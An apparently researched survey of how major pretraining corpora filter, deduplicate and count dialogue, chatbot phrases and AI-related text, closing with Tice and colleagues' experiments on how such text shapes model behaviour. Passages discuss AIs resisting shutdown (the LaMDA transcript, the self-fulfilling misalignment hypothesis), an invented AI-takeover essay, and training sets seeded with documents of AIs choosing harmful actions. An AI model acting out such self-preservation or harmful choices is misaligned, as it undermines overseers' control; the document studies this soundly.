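| The Pile, as trained | Stack Exchange | 23.8 | 6.0% | a question and up to three answers |
| The Pile, as trained | Film and television subtitles | 5.8 | 1.5% | the lines of a film or episode, without speakers' names |
| The Pile, as trained | Ubuntu chat logs | 4.3 | 1.1% | a week of messages from one channel |
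| The Pile, as trained | YouTube captions | 3.5 | 0.9% | the captions of one video |
| The Pile, as trained | Hacker News | 2.2 | 0.6% | a story's title and selected chains of comments |
| RedPajama-1T | Stack Exchange | 20 | 1.7% | a question with its answers |
| Dolma v1.6 | Reddit | 89 | 2.9% | a single post or comment |
| Dolma v1.7, as trained | Flan | 16 | 1.0% | an instruction and its answer |

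Dolma v1.7 also has a copy of RedPajama's Stack Exchange text. C4, RedPajama-V2 and FineWeb have no row because their dialogue comes only from crawled pages.

The Ubuntu logs are the closest to casual conversation. They record people asking for help with the Ubuntu operating system from July 2004 to September 2020. Gao and colleagues included them because live chat is more spontaneous than other writing online. The average document has about 200,000 tokens, so GPT-J, which is limited to 2,048 tokens, can process only about 1% of it at once, though that is still enough for dozens of messages. Several conversations often run through a channel at the same time, so the next message may be a reply to someone else.

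Many of the 173,651 YouTube videos whose captions are in The Pile are likely to be lectures with one speaker rather than conversations, because Gao and colleagues found them using search terms mostly on educational topics. They produced the terms by prompting a GPT-3 model and checking its suggestions by hand. If a video has captions in several languages, the document alternates between them minute by minute, in random order, which would interrupt any conversation.

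### Threads, single comments and forum pages

Discussions on Reddit and Hacker News form branching trees, because each comment or reply can receive several replies. A language model processes text as a single sequence, so corpus makers have to decide how to flatten these trees. This decision can matter more for dialogue than the amount of forum text they collect.

For Hacker News, Gao and colleagues started from each direct comment on a story and followed one chain of replies, choosing at each step the reply that had the most replies of its own. Suppose someone comments that they would never let a robot operate on them, and three people respond. If one response starts an argument and the other two get no replies, The Pile keeps the argument and drops the other two responses. Including every chain would have repeated the early comments many times, while keeping only one chain per story would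 have discarded most of the discussion.

The documents also include the commenters' names and separators between comments, so the training text shows where one person stops and another begins. The threads run to 20 September 2020, nearly four months after OpenAI presented GPT-3. They are probably The Pile's main source of public discussion of that model.

AI2 tested three ways of storing Reddit discussions for Dolma:

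- **Single items:** every post and comment is a separate document.
- **Partial threads:** comments from the same thread form a dialogue of limited depth, but the opening post is a separate document.
- **Full threads:** the opening post and all the comments are in one document, with indentation to show who is replying to whom.

Dolma stores each Reddit post or comment as a separate document because this format gave the best benchmark scores when AI2 trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens. AI2 suspects that the two versions that grouped comments into threads did worse because of the added formatting, or because whole threads contain many short and repetitive comments, but it did not test this.

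The eight benchmarks in AI2's evaluation suite include school science questions and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The experiment is good evidence that single comments help with such tasks, but none of the benchmarks measures conversation, so it doesn't show which format would best teach a model to reply to someone. Meta trained its OPT models on Reddit data from the same archive, but kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread.

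Dolma's other rules for Reddit also favour short essays over conversation. Comments must be at least 500 characters long, about 90 words, which excludes most quick replies. The minimum of three votes has a similar effect, because comments deep in a thread, where two people often argue back and forth, tend to get fewer votes. Dolma v1.6 has about 14 times as much Reddit text as The Pile has text from Ubuntu chats and Hacker News, but because of these rules it probably has far fewer complete exchanges. Part of an exchange can survive when a user quotes the comment they are answering.

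Stack Exchange has only two roles, asker and answerer, so it more closely matches a chatbot's work. For The Pile, Gao and colleagues kept up to three answers per question, each with at least three votes, and put "Q:" and "A:" before the text, hoping this would help models with question answering. The Pile has 15.6 million of these documents, most of them about programming. Training on it therefore exposes a model to many requests followed by useful replies, although humans wrote all the replies.

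In C4 and FineWeb, one crawled forum page can contain a whole discussion in its original order. If the extraction program keeps the replies, such a page may preserve more of an exchange than Dolma's separate Reddit comments do. Filters then remove more text. C4, for instance, drops lines without closing punctuation, which would remove most usernames and many casual replies and run the remaining posts together. Longpre and colleagues estimate that social media and forums supply 5.1% of C4, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate. That share would be about 8 billion tokens.

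Dolma v1.7 adds more artificial dialogue from Flan, a collection of instructions paired with answers. A typical entry might ask whether a film review is positive or negative and then give the correct answer. Flan is the closest thing to chatbot training data that was deliberately added to any of the five corpora. But it draws mainly on academic datasets older than ChatGPT, so its answers are rarely written in the voice of an AI. A model can therefore learn from Flan to follow instructions without learning how a chatbot talks about itself.

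### Assistant phrases in The Pile and Dolma

Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* provides the only detailed count of such self-descriptions in these corpora. The count used infini-gram to search The Pile and Dolma v1.7 for 44 strings. These represent 17 phrases, because many of the strings differ only in capitalization or apostrophe shape. Three of the phrases are controls, which are phrases people often use, such as "I don't have time".

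The same strings were counted in two smaller collections that AI2 used after pretraining to turn its OLMo 2 models into assistants. One has about 0.65 billion tokens of instructions with model answers. The other has about 0.53 billion tokens of paired answers, with one preferred to the other. The table gives the total count for all variants of each phrase, with rates per billion tokens in brackets.

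| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 (0) | 742 (0.28) | 1,737 (2,664) |
| as an AI, I | 8 (0.02) | 229 (0.09) | 4,458 (6,837) |
| I am an AI | 95 (0.25) | 1,795 (0.69) | 331 (508) |
| I am a language model | 0 (0) | 86 (0.03) | 27 (41) |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0 (0) | 96 (0.04) | 146 (224) |
| I don't have feelings | 903 (2.36) | 7,667 (2.94) | 114 (175) |
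| I don't have access | 27,684 (72.2) | 259,900 (99.8) | 475 (729) |
| I don't have time | 86,598 (225.9) | 954,419 (366.4) | 69 (106) |

The instruction data has more than twice as many instances of "as an AI language model" as Dolma, although Dolma is about 4,000 times larger. The rate in the instruction data is approximate because Šekrst estimated the data's size by assuming four characters per token. Other reasonable assumptions give rates from 2,398 to 2,931 per billion tokens, still thousands of times the rate in Dolma.

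The control phrases also differ between the collections. People say "I don't have time" three to four times as often as "I don't have access". In the instruction data, "I don't have access" is about seven times as common as "I don't have time", presumably because chatbots often explain that they can't see live information or private files. In Dolma, "I don't have time" outnumbers "I don't have access" by an even larger ratio than in The Pile, so chatbot language had not noticeably changed Dolma's everyday English.

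The zero for The Pile is unsurprising, since the phrase became common with ChatGPT, after the corpus was released. C4 is even older and should also have none, which a single infini-gram query could confirm. RedPajama-1T probably has very few. Dolma v1.6 may have fewer than v1.7, because only v1.7 contains RefinedWeb, which includes pages from as late as June 2023. FineWeb's 2024 release runs until April 2024, so it should have far more than any of these, but nobody has published a count.

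The matches for "I am an AI" are harder to interpret because the search would also find statements by people, such as "I am an AI researcher" and "I am an AI enthusiast". The rate in Dolma is almost three times that in The Pile, but this could reflect more people working in AI as well as more dialogue from machines. The Pile has only 95 matches, so someone could read them all. "I don't have feelings" is even less specific, because people often say it about a former partner.

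### Reported speech and what exact phrases miss

Four of Šekrst's phrases describe a conversation with a machine from the outside, as a novelist or journalist might. Relative to corpus size, these phrases are about one and a half times as common in Dolma as in The Pile.

| Phrase | The Pile | Per billion tokens | Dolma v1.7 | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the AI responded | 112 | 0.29 | 732 | 0.28 |
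| asked the chatbot | 3 | 0.01 | 404 | 0.16 |
| the chatbot said | 10 | 0.03 | 177 | 0.07 |
| the chatbot replied | 13 | 0.03 | 102 | 0.04 |
| All four | 138 | 0.36 | 1,415 | 0.54 |

"Asked the chatbot" is about 20 times as common in Dolma as in The Pile. Without it, the totals would be nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.39. The phrase fits news stories and blog posts about trying out ChatGPT, and Dolma has at least a couple of months of these. "The AI responded" is about equally common in both corpora. Many of the matches in The Pile may come from science fiction, or from players describing how a computer opponent reacted to an attack. Some will be copies, because The Pile repeats many of its sources.

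Šekrst concludes that pretraining text mostly depicts machines that talk, while post-training data presents a machine as the speaker. The many assistant phrases in the post-training data support the second claim. The near-absence of reported speech there is not further evidence, as Šekrst acknowledges. The two post-training collections contain only one match for reported speech, but they are so small that even at Dolma's rate we would expect only 0.6.

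The counts also leave out most invented dialogue, because it contains none of the 17 phrases. HAL 9000, for example, refuses an astronaut's order without saying "as an AI language model". The earlier estimate for The Pile's books was about 440 million training tokens of AI fiction. If one-tenth of that were conversation with the artificial character, it would come to 44 million tokens. The true share could easily be half or double that, but even half would far exceed the text around Šekrst's 138 reports of machine speech.

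Searching for exact phrases also misses real conversations. The Ubuntu channels had a help bot, known for many years as ubottu, that answered commands with stored messages. One of its standard replies told users that it was only a bot and that they shouldn't think it was intelligent. This is real, though very limited, human–machine dialogue from long before ChatGPT, and none of the 44 strings would match it. They would also miss the contracted "I'm an AI" and transcripts that identify the speakers only by name.

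In June 2022, a Google engineer published a widely read transcript in which replies from LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, described a deep fear of being switched off. C4 and The Pile are too old to include it. Dolma's web pages and FineWeb cover that period and could contain both the transcript and articles that quote it. A count of assistant phrases would miss such a transcript, even though it could teach a model more about how an AI might talk about being switched off than hundreds of copies of a stock disclaimer.

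Some matches are not dialogue, such as a chatbot's product description that an online shop posted with the disclaimer still at the top. Even if all 742 instances in Dolma came from separate conversations of 1,000 words, they would total about a million tokens, compared with about 16 billion in Flan. Most of the assistant-like text in Dolma v1.7 therefore probably comes from Flan, where the answers lack a chatbot's usual self-description.

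### Machine-written text in recent snapshots

Since late 2022, crawled web pages have included more and more text written by chatbots, most obviously where a chatbot's disclaimer was left in by mistake. This text is usually about subjects other than AI, but it can still expose a model trained on it to a chatbot's style of writing.

While building FineWeb, Hugging Face trained 192 small models, two for each of the 96 snapshots. Models trained on some of the most recent snapshots performed unusually well. To find out whether chatbot text might be the reason, the researchers measured how often seven expressions occurred in each snapshot: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into".

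The combined frequency of the seven words and phrases stayed roughly constant up to snapshot 2023-14, from the spring after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The trend is more informative than the level, because people also write "delve" and "dive into", and much chatbot text contains none of the seven. Only "as a large language model" is an assistant phrase, and Šekrst counted a different one. Hugging Face concluded that the newer text did not seem to drastically harm models of the size tested, but that the test could not show whether it helped.

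Later studies used detectors, programs trained to recognise machine-written text. The studies differ in how much they found, partly because they counted different things.

| Source | Pages examined | Share with signs of AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages from Common Crawl, July 2026 | about 10% |
| Pew Research Center | dated pages from after ChatGPT's release | over one-third |
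| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | crawlable pages, August 2026 | 22.9–24.4% |
| Axios, reporting Graphite's figures | new English articles and list articles, since early 2025 | about half |

The first figure in the table comes from Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which examined almost half a million pages from five years of crawls. A snapshot contains many pages that have been online for years, so its share of machine-written text is much lower than the share among new pages. The higher figure for pages published after ChatGPT's release is less certain, because only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random sample of the web.

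Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the company Graphite, based on 55,400 pages from Common Crawl. The share of new articles written primarily by AI reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has since levelled off at around half. Graphite looked only at articles of at least 100 words, including listicles, so its figure is weak evidence about forum threads or shop pages.

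The gap between the two estimates for summer 2026 is harder to explain. Both studies used the open Pangram detector and counted pages that AI had edited as well as pages it had written. Pew sampled only English pages, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects for the detector's mistakes and adjusts its sample to represent crawlable pages as a whole. Either difference could contribute to the gap, so a range of 10% to 24% is safer than a single figure.

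FineWeb's 2024 release must have a much lower share of machine-written text, because at most 17 of its 96 snapshots date from after ChatGPT's release. If all 17 had as much machine-written text as the web had in 2026, and all 96 snapshots were the same size, the share across the whole corpus would be 1.8% by Pew's estimate and about 4% by the higher one. The true share is probably well below that, since chatbots had written far less of the web by early 2024. It could be higher if FineWeb's filters are more likely to keep a chatbot's tidy sentences than human writing. The snapshots that Hugging Face has added since then contain more machine-written text, so the training data of two models that used different downloads of "FineWeb" may include quite different amounts of it.

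## Filtering rules and deduplication

After extracting plain text, corpus developers usually discard most of it by removing pages and lines that break fixed rules, pages that a small classifier scores badly, and repeated text. None of the five corpora has a rule about AI, but the rules affect AI-related text unevenly. C4's list of obscene words disproportionately removes long stories, and limits on short lines remove some chat transcripts, while an ordinary essay about AI risk passes almost every filter. Deduplication then determines how many copies of that essay remain, and FineWeb can keep dozens.

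### Fixed rules in C4, Dolma and FineWeb

A heuristic filter is a fixed rule, such as a minimum page length. Google wrote C4's rules to remove menus, error messages, code and other text that is not natural English. Dolma and FineWeb start from later rules that DeepMind wrote in 2021 for its language model Gopher, and add some of C4's. The table shows the rules that matter most for AI-related text.

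| Rule | C4 | Dolma v1.6, web pages | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score for being English | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Page length | at least 5 sentences | 50 to 100,000 words | 50 to 100,000 words, plus C4's minimum |
| Lines without closing punctuation | removes the lines | removes the lines, or pages where they are the majority | removes pages where at least 88% of lines lack it |
| Short lines | removes lines under 3 words | no rule | removes pages where at least 67% of lines are under 30 characters |
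| Repeated lines | no separate rule | removes pages where they exceed 30% of lines or characters | removes pages where they reach 10% of characters |
| Curly brackets | removes the page | no rule | removes the page |
| Obscene or toxic text | removes pages with a listed word | removes sentences that score above 0.4 for toxicity | removes pages from listed adult sites |

Dolma's punctuation rule has two entries because AI2 describes it as removing paragraphs in the main text of the Dolma paper but whole documents in the datasheet. Both places report that it flagged 22.73% of characters, so both descriptions must refer to the same filter. An essay would pass under either version, but a chat log with little punctuation would lose many of its lines under the first and be removed entirely under the second.

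Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules on the snapshot C4 came from. The punctuation rule improved scores on HellaSwag, the everyday-situations benchmark, more than any other single rule, but they left it out of FineWeb because it removed about 30% of the tokens. To find gentler rules, they compared two versions of a 2013 snapshot, one of which had visibly more adverts and lists of keywords. They looked for statistics that differed between the two versions, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and set limits that would mostly catch pages typical of the worse version. They kept three of the 16 candidate limits, on punctuation, short lines and repeated lines, which together remove about 22% of the tokens.

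The main text of the FineWeb paper gives the limit on repeated lines as 10% of a page's characters, but an appendix gives it as 1%. Which figure is correct could determine whether FineWeb keeps chatbot transcripts. For example, a blogger might copy a long conversation in which the labels "You" and "ChatGPT" have their own lines. If a typical question has 60 characters and a typical reply 600, the labels make up about 1.5% of the text, so the page would pass a 10% limit but fail a 1% limit.

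The curly-bracket rule mostly affects technical writing, because many programming languages and LaTeX use these brackets. C4 and FineWeb therefore lose many tutorials on building AI systems, and the rule is probably one reason FineWeb has so little LaTeX. The upper limit on page length affects fiction. A 120,000-word robot novel on a single web page is too long for FineWeb or for Dolma's web pages, but it could pass if its author put each chapter on a separate page.

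AI2 found that Dolma's filters for quality, toxic content and repeated text overlap very little in what they remove, so the amounts they remove add up. A page that passes one filter is hardly more likely to pass the next.

C4's rules may narrow the range of writing in a corpus in ways that benchmarks don't detect. Weber and colleagues trained 468-million-parameter models on differently filtered versions of one RedPajama-V2 snapshot, then measured the models' perplexity (higher is worse) on the varied texts in Paloma.

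| Version of the snapshot | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on Paloma |
|---|---|---|
| No filters | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Near-duplicates removed, Gopher rules | 37.6 | 34.5 |
| Near-duplicates removed, C4 rules | 36.8 | 56.9 |

The model trained with C4's rules did slightly better on benchmarks than the one trained without filters, but was far worse at predicting varied text. Part of the gap in prediction could come from formatting, since a model trained on text without curly brackets will predict code badly. The test doesn't show how much comes from forums, fiction or any other type of writing.

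### C4's obscenity list and its alternatives

C4 removes any page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", whose creators wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues give "porn" and "sex" as examples from the list, but "sex" is also an ordinary word in writing about AI. The filter would remove an article on whether a hiring program discriminates by "race or sex", or a philosopher's essay on sex robots.

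Judging by the sizes of C4 with and without this rule, the list removes 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The average removed document has about 1,400 tokens, over three times as many as the average remaining document.

Long pages are at greater risk because they have more chances to include a listed word. If an author uses one such word in every 20,000, and the words are spread at random, the chance that a page of *n* words has none is

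(1 − 1/20,000)^n

If one word in 20,000 is on C4's blocklist and these words occur at random, the chance that a text contains none of them and passes the filter is 98% for a 500-word news item, 61% for a 10,000-word story and less than 1% for a 100,000-word novel. In practice, swear words cluster, so more long texts survive than this formula predicts. Still, a long story about a robot is much more likely to be removed than a short news report about one, and the stories that remain in C4 probably include a disproportionate amount of children's fiction.

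Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the documents the list removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The study did not look for fiction or AI as a theme, so nobody knows how many robot stories the list removed.

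AI2 filtered Dolma with classifiers instead of a word list. It trained them on online comments that people had labelled as toxic, threatening, insulting or obscene, and it removed individual sentences, not whole pages. A story with one obscene word would usually stay in the corpus, perhaps without the sentence containing that word. The hate classifier also learned from threats, so it might remove a sentence in which a robot promises to kill the crew and leave the rest of the story, making the robot seem less threatening.

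AI2 chose a lenient cutoff of 0.4, which removed 5.5–7.3% of the text in its tests. A cutoff of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9% and generally gave better benchmark results, but would have left too little text for the planned corpus. The stricter cutoff would probably also have removed many more violent scenes from science fiction.

FineWeb rejects pages whose addresses are on a blocklist called UT1. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools commonly use UT1 to control internet access, and its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Some of these entries are sites where only part of the user-posted material is adult. If a large fan-fiction site is on the list, FineWeb lacks all of its stories, including those about friendly robots. A researcher could check whether a site is missing by searching the addresses that FineWeb stores with its documents.

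### Quality classifiers in The Pile, RedPajama and FineWeb-Edu

A quality classifier is a small model trained to distinguish text its developers consider good from ordinary web pages. Corpus developers then keep the pages it scores highest. Its effect on AI-related text depends largely on the examples of good text it was trained on.

Gao and colleagues filtered The Pile's Common Crawl pages with a classifier trained on examples like the pages in WebText, the training data of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came from links that Reddit users had upvoted. They did not apply the classifier to the robot novels in Books3. Reddit users often share technology news and opinion, so the classifier probably favors essays about AI over amateur fiction.

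The first of RedPajama-1T's two Wikipedia-based filters measures how well a simple statistical model trained on Wikipedia predicts each page. It divides the pages into "head", "middle" and "tail", and Weber and colleagues dropped the tail, where the predictions were worst. The same procedure in RedPajama-V2 puts 72% of the English documents and 59% of the English tokens in the tail. First-person stories and chats are likely to end up in the tail, since encyclopedias rarely use "I" and "you".

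The second filter scores how much a page resembles the pages that Wikipedia articles cite. Weber and colleagues collected 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages as examples and discarded Common Crawl pages that scored below 0.25, which left a collection about the size of the one in LLaMA's training data. The classifier uses single words and ignores their order, so "the robot killed the engineer" and "the engineer killed the robot" get the same score. It can favour the vocabulary of news and reference works, but it cannot detect whether a page presents AI as dangerous.

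AI2 decided against a quality classifier for Dolma v1.6. It used the same Wikipedia-based scores as RedPajama but kept the pages in all three groups, including the 49.6% in the lowest. Dolma v1.6 should therefore have more informal writing about AI, such as personal blogs and amateur stories, than RedPajama-1T's Common Crawl pages. The difference is less certain for v1.7, which has stricter filters and, by Penedo and colleagues' count, 1.2 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, about half as many as v1.6.

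FineWeb-Edu adds a quality classifier, which FineWeb lacks. To build it, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching. A page gets its third point if it is coherent and introduces ideas from the school curriculum. The researchers focused the scoring instructions on primary and middle school to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate these scores and kept every page it scored at least 3, which left about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

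A clear explanation of what a neural network is would probably pass the filter. An argument that AI companies should stop training larger models might not, even if well written, because it has less to do with the school curriculum. A story about robots would usually fail unless it came with something like a lesson plan.

### How the classifiers change topics and formats

Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu had more pages on education and on history, culture and politics. It had fewer on business, finance and law, on travel and real estate, and on entertainment, film and theatre. This last category includes many descriptions of fictional machines.

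Their perplexity tests give a more detailed, though indirect, view.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Books from RedPajama | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Wikipedia on mass media | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| Wikipedia on computing | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Wikipedia on philosophy | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| Wikipedia on fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |

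The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did much worse than the one trained on FineWeb on articles about entertainment and somewhat worse on books, which suggests that its training data contained fewer film descriptions and less fiction. It also did slightly worse on computing, even though educational pages might be expected to include a lot of computer science. The focus on school-level material may be the reason. FineWeb-Edu could therefore have a larger share of philosophical writing about AI without having a larger share of technical writing about it.

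*Organize the Web* studies the quality classifiers from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The researchers sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as science and technology, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They trained models with a billion parameters on different selections of this text. The average benchmark score was 51.6% without a quality classifier, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's and 55.1% with DCLM's.

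The researchers also measured how much of each gain came from the changed mix of topics and formats alone. For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the mix accounted for up to 84% of the gain, so the classifier works largely by choosing certain kinds of page. The mix it selected was close to the one that best suited MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge. The MMLU mix has much more science and technology, some extra history and health, and a larger share of academic writing and question-and-answer forums. When FineWeb-Edu leaves out a robot story, even a good one, it is probably mostly because the page is fiction.

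DCLM's classifier also favours certain formats, but reproducing its mix of topics and formats without using it to select individual pages gave considerably worse results. The classifier's examples of good text are mostly conversations with GPT-4, so it may favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers. The 9.30% keyword figure comes from pages that had already passed this classifier, which is another reason not to apply the figure to the five corpora.

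*AboutMe* (2024) compares websites by how their creators describe themselves and tests ten filters on them. One filter raised blogs from 1.7% of the websites to 2.7%. Another raised them only to 1.8% and left sites about writing and books, which may include many authors' own pages, at 1.8%. The study concludes that some quality classifiers in effect select pages by topic, and that language filters can miss English text from some parts of the world.

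None of these studies treats AI as a separate topic. *Organize the Web* would probably classify an essay about superintelligence as science and technology, along with pages about batteries and birds. A change in the size of that category therefore doesn't show how the number of such essays changed, if at all.

### Three pages in every pipeline

Three invented pages show how differently the rules can treat AI-related text:

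- **The robot story** has 3,000 words in normal paragraphs. A ship's engineer swears once at the robot, using a word on C4's list.
- **The takeover essay** has 2,000 words and comes from a personal website. It argues that an AI could gain control of a country's power grid, and contains no listed words or curly brackets.
- **The chat transcript** has 80 lines, such as "are you awake" and "yes i am always awake", from a conversation with an old chatbot. Three-quarters of the lines are under 30 characters, and 40% end in punctuation.

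Suppose Common Crawl copied all three and the extraction program kept their text intact. In the table, "probably" marks results that depend on a classifier's score. The other results follow from fixed rules.

| Pipeline | Robot story | Takeover essay | Chat transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | dropped: obscenity list | kept | kept, but loses at least 48 of its 80 lines: punctuation rule |
| The Pile, Common Crawl pages | probably kept: no obscenity list, fluent prose | probably kept: resembles pages shared on Reddit | probably dropped: unlike pages shared on Reddit |
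| RedPajama-1T, Common Crawl pages | probably dropped: unlike Wikipedia and its sources | probably kept: vocabulary of news and reports | probably dropped: unlike Wikipedia and its sources |
| RedPajama-V2, raw | kept | kept | kept |
| Dolma v1.6 | kept, probably without the swearing: toxicity filter | kept, perhaps without a violent sentence | dropped or cut by more than half: punctuation rule |
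| FineWeb | kept, unless its website is on the adult list | kept | dropped: short-line rule |
| FineWeb-Edu | probably dropped: low educational score | could go either way | dropped before scoring |

The essay does best because it resembles the prose the filters were designed to keep. It could also appear in RedPajama-1T twice, since that corpus includes all of C4. C4 removes the story because of a single word, and would have kept it if the engineer had said "damn thing" instead, which is not on the list.

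C4 keeps at most 32 of the transcript's lines, and these might not be recognisable as dialogue, because one answer could directly follow another. A conversation with ChatGPT would be more likely to survive filtering, because its replies are usually long and well punctuated. FineWeb's limit on short lines therefore favours conversations with recent chatbots over those with older ones. Some screenplays could fail for the same reason as the transcript, if the characters' names and most of their speeches are on short separate lines.

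### How each corpus removes repeated text

Corpus makers remove repeated text because it wastes training time and makes models more likely to memorise passages. Their methods differ in whether they compare sentences, paragraphs or pages, and in how much of the corpus they search for copies. The table shows what would probably happen to two more invented texts if they passed the other filters: an essay on AI risk that stays online for years, and a news agency's story about a dangerous robot, published on 40 newspaper sites in the same month.

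| Corpus | What is compared | Where | The essay | The news story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | passages of three sentences | one snapshot | one copy | one full copy and scraps of the rest |
| The Pile, Common Crawl pages | whole pages, near matches | the Common Crawl pages | about one copy | about one copy |
| RedPajama-1T, Common Crawl pages | paragraphs, exact matches | separate parts of each of five snapshots | up to five copies | possibly several copies |
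| RedPajama-V2, with marked duplicates removed | whole pages, exact matches | all 84 snapshots | one copy of each version | up to 40 copies |
| Dolma v1.6, web pages | addresses, whole pages and paragraphs, exact matches | all 25 snapshots | one copy | one full copy and scraps of the rest |
| FineWeb | whole pages, near matches | each snapshot separately | up to one copy per snapshot | about one copy per snapshot |

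C4's deduplication can remove a well-known quotation from nearly every page that includes it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* says that C4 keeps only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, are three sentences long, and many websites quote them in full. Only one page would keep the laws in that exact wording, while hundreds of others might discuss laws that are no longer in their text. Penedo and colleagues describe the rule as comparing three lines, in which case the result also depends on how each page breaks the quotation into lines.

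Dolma's method could have a similar effect. AI2 first removed pages with the same address, which eliminated 53.2% of the documents, and then pages with identical text, which eliminated 14.9% of the rest. Finally, it removed repeated paragraphs. This mostly catches standard text, such as an author's note that appears under every article, but it would also remove a much-quoted paragraph from a famous warning about AI, including from essays that respond to it.

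RedPajama-V2 leaves duplicates in the raw collection and marks them so that users can remove them. Weber and colleagues worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so the newest copy of each page is unmarked. Removing the marked copies from the better-scoring English part cuts its tokens by 45%. The method compares the text before any cleaning, so a single new menu entry makes an otherwise unchanged essay count as a different page. RedPajama-V2 also includes data for finding near matches, but finding them takes extra work.

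### Why FineWeb keeps copies from different years

Penedo and colleagues used a technique called MinHash, which finds pages that are similar without comparing every pair in full. It works in four steps:

1. The program splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. It applies 112 hash functions, which turn each sequence into what looks like a random number, and records the lowest number that each function produces for the page.
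3. It arranges the 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight.
4. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group.

The more sequences two pages share, the more likely their lowest numbers are to match. If *s* is their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the program treats them as duplicates is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The probability that FineWeb's MinHash deduplication matches two documents as duplicates is 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.85. Copies of the same report printed in forty newspapers under different headlines would almost certainly count as duplicates, while two journalists' separate reports on the same robot accident would not.

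At first, Penedo and colleagues searched for duplicates across all 96 snapshots. They began with the newest and removed any older page that matched one already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result were hardly better than those trained on the text before deduplication.

To find out why deduplicating across all snapshots had barely improved performance, the FineWeb team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept and another on text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept pages had more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. One plausible explanation is that good pages tend to stay online, so deduplication had kept a newer copy and removed the 2013 one, while junk pages often disappear before they can be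 copied again.

The FineWeb researchers then removed duplicates only within each snapshot. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them were clearly better. The remaining filters reduced the dataset to 15 trillion tokens.

Old essays on AI risk can recur across FineWeb's snapshots. In a later test, FineWeb's researchers kept only one page per URL, which removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens, so each piece of text had occurred about three and a half times on average. Models trained without the extra copies performed worse, so the researchers left the copies in the corpus.

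The number of copies matters even for a model that trains on only part of FineWeb. Some of Hugging Face's test models trained on a random 350 billion of the 15 trillion tokens. In a sample of that size, an essay with 60 copies would appear 1.4 times on average, while one with two copies would have only about a 5% chance of appearing. The sample is therefore much more likely to include a well-known essay about superintelligence from 2014 than an equally well-known one about ChatGPT from early 2024.

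## What controlled training runs predict

Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence that the amount of AI-related text in a corpus affects how a model behaves. They trained models on different amounts of such text and then gave them situations in which an AI could misbehave. Removing the text changed the models' choices noticeably, and adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs changed them a great deal. The five corpora differ far less from one another than these training sets did, so models trained on them should differ clearly in what they know about AI but only slightly, if at all, in how they behave.

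### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

If a text begins "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a chance to avoid being switched off, a base model has to predict what an AI would do. Its training data on that question is largely novels, essays and news. If those mostly show machines that lie and resist, the model is likely to continue the text with an AI that does the same.

Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, set out this idea in a March 2025 essay and called it "self-fulfilling misalignment". (A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

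The hypothesis requires a model to turn descriptions into behaviour. Suppose thousands of web pages mention that one airline's chatbot always answers in rhyme. A model told that it is this chatbot might start to rhyme, even if its training data contained none of the chatbot's replies. Researchers call this out-of-context learning.

### Four training sets and 4,174 questions

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, the filtered Common Crawl corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. There were four main conditions:

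- **Unfiltered:** the ordinary text.
- **Filtered:** the same text without the documents that the keyword list had flagged, which repeats of other documents replaced.
- **Misaligned documents added:** the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
- **Aligned documents added:** the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which an AI chooses the acceptable action, often after considering the harmful one.

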